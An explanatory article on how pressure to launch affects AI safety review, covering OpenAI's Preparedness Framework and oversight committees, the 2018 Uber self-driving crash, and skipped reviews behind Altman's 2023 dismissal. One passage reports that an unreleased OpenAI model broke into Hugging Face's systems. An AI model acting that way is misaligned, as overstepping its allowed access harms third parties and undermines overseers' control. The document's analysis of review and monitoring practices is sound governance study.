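# Executive pressure to release AI products and its effect on safety review

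## How an AI company decides to release a model

AI companies test their models before releasing them. The executives who set the launch date usually also decide what to do when a test reveals a problem, so the people with the most reason to release a model decide whether to hold it back. This arrangement drew attention in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. People were still arguing about it in 2026, when OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and its rival Anthropic (the maker of Claude) both held models back.

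This testing and the judgement that follows it are usually called safety review. Some reviewers can veto a release, while others can only advise, and someone senior may override their objection and go ahead. Outsiders often struggle to tell which kind of reviewer a company has, because a charter can give a committee "oversight" of releases without specifying whether the committee can stop one.

### From training to launch

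OpenAI, for example, has published its procedure in some detail. The central document is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025). It covers only "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It handles other problems, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or gives poor medical advice, outside the framework.

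Engineers first train a model by running large quantities of text, code and images through it and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts the material well. They then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model might be dangerous before it is finished, the company can test a partially trained version. Otherwise, the formal tests come before release.

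Capability tests measure what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. Testers ask it about five stages of making a biological weapon, which OpenAI lists as ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They also check whether it can do practical tasks such as ordering precursor materials online. They use a version that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best available software tools. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound, because people keep finding new ways to get better results from a model.

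Many of these tests run automatically. OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a danger level, and staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group may conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". That can include laboratory studies by outside evaluators, and red-teaming, in which in-house or hired experts look for ways to make the model fail.

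In biology, a model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what 2021 tools offered. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent or carry out the whole engineering process without a person. Under its own rules, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt further development of any such model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. Rules like these set launch-blocking criteria, which are test results or findings that a company must resolve before release.

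Engineers then build the safeguards and try to break them. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to monitor conversations for misuse, ban accounts, or limit the strongest abilities to customers whose identity the company has checked. Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The SAG reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. OpenAI asks it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

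The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership. If leadership approves, the company launches the model, usually with a system card. This document, also called a model card, is a public report on the model's tests and safeguards. A company may instead choose a staged release, giving the model to a limited group first and widening access later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes an extra stage between research and public release, in which staff use the model. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage. Staff use carries its own risks because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a public launch, reviewers re-examine the alarms that monitoring raised during staff use, and outside testers examine the most capable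 models. Monitoring continues after launch, with AI agents and human investigators searching across accounts for people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, or trying to copy the model.

This procedure leaves room for pressure in two ways. OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", and it relies on what it calls "holistic judgment" even to find that a model has crossed a threshold. It also did not set a minimum number of days for any step. In 2025, it wrote that it could now release better models more often than ever and needed tests suited to a faster pace. Automation is a reasonable response, but the deep dives depend on people and laboratories, which don't speed up in the same way.

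The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Who has the last word at OpenAI

The SAG's recommendation is not binding. In an appendix on decision-making, OpenAI gives "all final decisions" to its leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the go or no-go decision and may accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI explains that the group therefore cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its opinion.

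OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG and its chair, who settles the group's view when needed. Members serve one-year terms, so management could remove someone who annoyed it over a launch by letting their term lapse. The SAG also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them, so management can rewrite a rule as well as decide a case under it. An override of the group's recommendation would leave a record, because OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the decision at launch, but its list of planned disclosures does not mention dissent within the group.

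Section 4.3 of the framework, on "marginal risk", also lets management lower the safeguards OpenAI requires of itself if a rival releases a system with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. Strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm once someone who wants to do harm can use the rival's system instead. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up.

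The public announcement is a real constraint because management can't use the clause quietly. But OpenAI itself assesses the overall risk, and the people doing so will be watching a competitor take customers. The floor requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards above the other developer's, however low those are, so if several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful of them would set the standard for the rest. OpenAI included the floor "to avoid a race to the bottom", and it would slow one, but it would be hard to argue that it prevents one.

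OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above management. In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of its board under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2025 framework gives the committee a fairly weak role. It has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and demand reports, while the board as a whole may reverse leadership's decisions.

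The committee's stronger powers come from an agreement between OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built a business under it. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits for shareholders while pursuing a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Both attorneys general supervise OpenAI as a charity and had been reviewing the plan. They agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

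Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order OpenAI to take precautions, and can even stop a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured matching terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

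The chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the committee can stop that decision from taking effect. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the committee has the final say on new models, which is true if the committee chooses to act. It has acted at least twice, since Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had made two formal requests for delay.

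The committee's freedom to say no depends partly on who its members' colleagues are. According to the critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company that the Foundation is supposed to control. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control and joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. The bargain with the states required a second director who was not on the company's board within a year, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. He wrote on joining that he did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

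Directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions whichever board they are sitting on, so the overlap arguably matters little, but only if everyone can recognise a safety question when it comes up. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it interprets the phrase "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics from two advocacy organisations, made this point in September. They added that the contract giving the SSC its approval right is not public, and that the committee consists of part-time board members with no publicly identifiable dedicated staff. They also quoted trial testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The critics are campaigners and read the evidence unkindly, but OpenAI could answer them on staffing and the contract by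 publishing a few pages.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The following month, the company proposed letting senior managers veto training runs, though not releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review this documentation, and each could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for it in their performance reviews.

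### The final decision at other companies

Most large developers now have a frontier AI safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability among the elements these policies share. By accountability, it means oversight both inside and outside the company. METR also cautions that each policy is unique.

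In the versions that four of them published in 2025, the companies keep the final decision in-house. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after an "appropriate" governance body has accepted the safety argument, and the bodies it names are internal Google councils. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates. In 2022 and 2023, it also shared with OpenAI a Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review major releases. Meta gives the decision to senior leadership after a review by a mixed team. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks but left the release decision with management. None of the four has a body with power like the SSC's to halt a release under an agreement with a state.

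### Where the pressure to launch comes from

Competitors' launch dates are the most visible source of pressure to release. If a company plans to release a model in June and a competitor releases one in May, June may now seem late, and another two weeks of testing becomes harder to justify even though the company's model hasn't changed. Section 4.3 of the safety document acknowledges that competitors' actions affect how careful a company can usefully be.

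The need for revenue puts steadier pressure on a company to release. By the time reviewers see a finished model, the company has already paid to train it, and the model earns nothing from the public until it launches. Safety measures also cost money to run. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to their computing needs.

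Investors expect growth, and a company preparing to go public has more of them to satisfy. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards in July 2026, while it was considering going public in 2027. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial interest, since its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. The stake is meant to fund charitable work, but a long delay to an important model would presumably reduce its value.

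Founders may also want to release a product for reasons beyond expected revenue. Founder control is a founder's power, through votes or ownership, to make decisions that the board cannot in practice reverse. Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta, where his special shares carry a majority of the votes. An employee who loses an argument with an ordinary chief executive can hope that the board will step in, but under founder control even a concerned board may be unable to change the decision.

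These motives are poor evidence that anyone cut a particular test short. Finding out whether someone did requires looking at individual releases.

### Four questions to ask of any release

Four questions help describe a release decision: who could say no, who could overrule them, how long the reviewers had, and what happened to the people who objected. They apply to self-driving cars as well as chatbots. Answering them separately helps when a company has an impressive review committee but gave it only three days.

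Whether someone can block a release is best judged by looking for a time when they did, because nobody may dare to use a veto that exists on paper. The search should also trace who could overrule them, up to a person or body whose decisions no one can reverse. At OpenAI this takes some care even with the SSC, because the memorandum with California requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but not to obtain consent.

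Review time is best counted from the day reviewers received the version the company meant to release, because results from an earlier version may no longer hold. Testing is compressed when a company sets the launch date first and shortens the tests to fit it. A short review is not necessarily compressed, because a small update to a model that testers know well may need only a few days.

How a company treats employees who object to a release can affect whether their colleagues raise concerns later. OpenAI gives every employee a formal route for reporting suspected breaches of the framework and commits to investigating reports, but whether employees use such a route depends on what they think will happen if they do. Researchers use the term organisational silence for employees withholding concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or to harm them. When nobody objects to a launch,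 it may therefore be because the launch was safe or because employees had stopped raising objections.

### The rules behind the review

No law in the United States requires an AI company to obtain a government licence before it releases a general-purpose model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Each developer writes its own framework and faces civil penalties for breaking it. The act also protects some employees who report serious dangers.

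The European Union goes further on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must itself decide, before release, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and document its reasons for the EU's AI Office.

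OpenAI answers both sets of rules with one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It is broader in some respects than the Preparedness Framework. It covers harmful manipulation, and it counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a systemic risk, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties. Under the new framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above the acceptable level. The document adds little about who makes the decision. It gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes, but for details of deployment governance it refers back to the appendix that puts the chief executive in charge.

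Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. It argues that SB 53's penalties attach to the Frontier Governance Framework, so promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, such as halting development of a Critical model, lack the same legal backing. It also noted that OpenAI now "may" seek outside input on its tests. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because the older commitment to outside testing applied only where OpenAI considered it warranted and feasible. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach and in places goes beyond what the law requires. Both descriptions can be true, and together they mean that OpenAI could drop some of its strictest release commitments without breaking SB 53.

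## Uber's self-driving car tests and the fatal crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 belonging to the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), Uber's self-driving unit.

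ATG's managers had to decide whether unfinished software was safe enough to use around the public, and with what safeguards. An AI company faces much the same decision with a new model, although Uber was testing a prototype rather than releasing a product.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Uber supplied those data and took part in the investigation, so the timings are reliable, but the reasons given for Uber's design choices come mostly from Uber.

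### The last six seconds

The car located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
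| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
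| 0.02 | None recorded | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking them as a pedestrian for a while, and it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber could have anticipated this situation, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

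The next problem was that the software delayed emergency braking. ATG defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the force of gravity, or for a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber attributed the delay to the software's false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason.

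After the delay, the car would brake up to its limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay used up all but 0.2 seconds of the time left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB accepted that a delay might be technically reasonable in a prototype, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

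The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate the system's performance. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

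### From two operators to one

With the car's automatic protections reduced, safety depended heavily on the person in the driver's seat. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. Uber said a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

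The NTSB concluded that Uber's switch from two operators to one removed a backup and gave the remaining operator more to do. She had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague to notice a hazard or remind her to pay attention. People are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, a problem known as automation complacency. Vasquez, the operator in the crash, had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

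Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although it classed phone use while driving as a firing offence. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

### Who was responsible for safety

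ATG had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager to assess the risks of road testing. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did that job. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that ATG had a technical "System Safety" team, and that Uber relied on company values such as "We do the right thing. Period." for wider guidance. According to techyes (2019), Uber acknowledged that it had no formal safety plan but argued that its policies and engineering practices together could count as one.

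Under this arrangement, the person responsible for keeping the test programme running was also responsible for judging whether it was too dangerous. Arizona did not provide an outside check either, because it required no application or safety plan from a company testing with a person in the car. The state suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

### The demonstration for Khosrowshahi

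The NTSB's account leaves out the pressures that journalists found inside ATG. Dara Khosrowshahi considered closing the unit after he became Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017, but decided that it mattered to Uber's future, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). ATG's Arizona team then hoped to show its progress during his planned visit with a ride in which no human had to intervene.

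*Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) used company documents to report that, in March 2018, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies were driving on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

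For an investigation published in November 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven unnamed current and former ATG employees and read internal emails. The investigation described preparations for "Dara's ride", planned for around April, and for a public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document asking for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration.

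As 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains, a self-driving car that brakes for every possible hazard will often brake for nothing. Engineers can make the ride smoother by having the car react to fewer things, but this makes it more likely to ignore a real person. Some ATG engineers told Business Insider that they were appalled by the focus on comfort while the software still had trouble recognising pedestrians and predicting their movements.

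Two days after the product document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could startle other drivers, and they expected the operator to handle real emergencies. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its hard braking.

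The employees also said that bonuses rewarded some staff for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had since ended them. Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". For example, the emphasis on miles driven without human help could make operators reluctant to take control.

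### Robbie Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the unit, other executives and company lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December after checking it with current and former employees, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

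Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He complained that some operators appeared to lack proper training or vetting, and he asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also said Uber had not properly investigated near misses, as Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reported.

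Miller's figure for February is hard to reconcile with the records Uber gave investigators. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been including minor damage and cars that people were driving. His request for a second operator did not depend on the exact count, and the NTSB later criticised Uber's decision to use only one.

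Uber was still testing with one operator per car when Herzberg died, five days after Miller's email. Miller left the company that month. Managers could have paused the test programme while they considered his email, even if five days was too short to reorganise it. They stopped public-road testing at every site the day after the crash.

Business Insider reported that an unnamed lead safety driver had emailed a similar complaint to Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, a couple of days before the crash. This may have been a separate warning or Miller's warning, loosely described. Several employees told the publication that Meyhofer had been getting frustrated with people he considered naysayers. If so, that would have discouraged others from raising concerns, but the claim comes from unnamed colleagues, some of whom disliked him.

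### The operator, the prosecutors and the company

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no activity. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

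The NTSB found that ATG's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that the NTSB should not have made the operator the probable cause and Uber merely a contributor, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips. The NTSB's own description of people as very poor at this kind of monitoring supports his argument. Still, watching television during a dull task is different from becoming inattentive, and Uber's rules prohibited phone use.

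In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its report, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled a lawsuit brought by Herzberg's husband and daughter.

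Uber commissioned an outside review, led by the law firm LeClairRyan and former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart. The reviewers warned that building a safety culture would take time, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Each car carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

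Uber had also removed the one-second delay and worked with Volvo to keep the manufacturer's emergency braking on. It created a safety department separate from the development and testing teams, and any ATG employee could now ask for testing to be suspended. The NTSB welcomed these changes and recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected this to take four to five years, but it sold ATG to another developer, Aurora, well before then.

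### Deadline pressure as a cause

Unlike the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, the NTSB's investigation did not examine whether a deadline contributed to the crash. Its final report does not mention Khosrowshahi's ride, the year-end demonstration or Miller's email. The closest evidence in the report is Uber's statement that switching to one operator per car allowed the company to increase the number of test cars. This shows that Uber wanted to test more, but not that anyone was trying to meet a deadline.

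The order of events also complicates the argument. The product team's request for smoother rides cannot explain the move to one operator, which Uber had begun earlier. Uber decided to suppress hard braking two days after the request, and one employee told Business Insider that this might make the ride smoother. But the engineers gave a different reason at the time, which matches the concern about false alarms that Uber later described to investigators.

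Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that Uber had dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". That is hard to reconcile with the intervention figures in the New York Times, although managers who know the software is poor can still be too confident that an operator will catch its mistakes.

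Pressure remains a plausible reason why ATG did not pause testing to add safeguards. Once its cars were off the road, Uber took nine months to resolve the conflict with Volvo's braking system and bring back the second operator. If ATG had begun a pause of that length in autumn 2017, it would have missed the April ride, and the unit's leaders reportedly feared closure at the time. Yet neither the NTSB nor Business Insider identified an executive who had considered such a pause and rejected it for the sake of the demonstration. The desire for a public success continued after the crash. In September 2018, with the cars still grounded, ATG's senior leaders heard at a meeting that the unit had to put on a very public demonstration by 2019, according to documents read by Business Insider.

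## OpenAI's safety board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on 17 November 2023. He was reinstated within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The grievances behind the vote included two disputes over safety review. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India before the companies' joint review body had approved it, and Altman had allegedly given a false reason for not submitting a later model to that body.

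Many of the details come from a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and whose company xAI competes with it, had sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose to make money. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified in video depositions, which are recorded interviews under oath. Lawyers for both sides can question the witness, so a deposition is better evidence than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper. These witnesses were not neutral, since Toner and McCauley had given up their board seats in the dispute and Murati now runs a rival AI company. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

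### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed releases jointly through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and was building OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine. It could release a model to the public without OpenAI launching anything, so a review of only OpenAI's launches would have missed some releases. But the joint board also let Microsoft help judge releases it stood to gain from.

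The DSB seems to have had a veto. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, in which the DSB approved one proposed feature but not others. That would make little sense if the DSB were purely advisory.

The DSB had few standards for judging a model. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, after both disputes, so the DSB worked without those public thresholds. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Without settled tests, reviewers have a harder time defending a delay to an executive who wants to launch.

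### Microsoft's test in India

Before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. Hagey found that Microsoft did so without the Deployment Safety Board's approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

It is less clear what Altman knew beforehand. Commenting on Hagey's reporting in *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, which would mean he knew about it in advance. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he failed to inform the board. He may have bypassed the reviewers by approving an unreviewed test, or he may have learned of it later and hidden the breach from the board. Both would be serious, but the evidence for the second is stronger.

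Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the model in the India test posed no great risk. The test used an early form of the Bing chatbot known as Sydney. Thezvi is more concerned, arguing that records of Sydney's behaviour entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. This is speculative, and even if he is right, most of those records probably came from Bing's much larger public launch in February 2023, which would have happened anyway.

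The reason to take the episode seriously is therefore the breach of procedure. The DSB's reviewers had no time with the model before people began using it. Microsoft, one of the two companies running the review, skipped it, and nobody appears to have faced any consequences. Microsoft could reasonably have concluded that the DSB's approval was optional.

Toner had another reason to doubt what she was hearing about the DSB. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

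### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

On the second dispute, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, had given a different account from Altman's.

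The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in longer documents. OpenAI announced it on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. McCauley named it in her deposition, according to a courtroom report on the site Sarkariforms. Sworn evidence from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, points to the same model. In autumn 2023 he wrote the independent directors a memo with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, calls this "the Turbo matter".

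Whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo is harder to establish. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, but he was asking an expert witness to assume this, and the expert had no knowledge of the facts. Thezvi, relying on Hagey, refers to a "decision not to go through the safety board", which suggests that OpenAI skipped the review. In answer to Eddy, Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He also said that he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but had since realised that he knew only what others had told him.

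Eddy used that admission to attack the accusation. All the screenshots in that section of the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Sutskever told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This is a good criticism of the memo but a weak one of Murati's testimony, because she was describing what Altman had said to her directly. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have been less definite than he later remembered. If Kwon's recollection is accurate, Murati's account shows that what Altman told her was wrong, but showing that he lied would also require evidence of what he believed at the time.

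Thezvi thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself, but objects to the alleged lie about the lawyers. It may be reasonable to exempt a variant of a released model from a full review, since testers already know a good deal about it. But someone has to decide which models count as new. If the chief executive can settle that by reporting what the lawyers think, the DSB has no chance to object and he doesn't need to override it.

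Molo put his assumptions to an expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion depends on Molo's version of events. His reasoning is still sound, because directors who learn afterward that an unreviewed model was harmless don't know whether anyone will review the next one.

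### What the directors knew

By November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and company president Greg Brockman worked at OpenAI, while Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. The independent members oversaw the company part-time and depended on its managers to tell them what it was doing. McCauley testified that the structure could work only if the leadership kept the board informed. She said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

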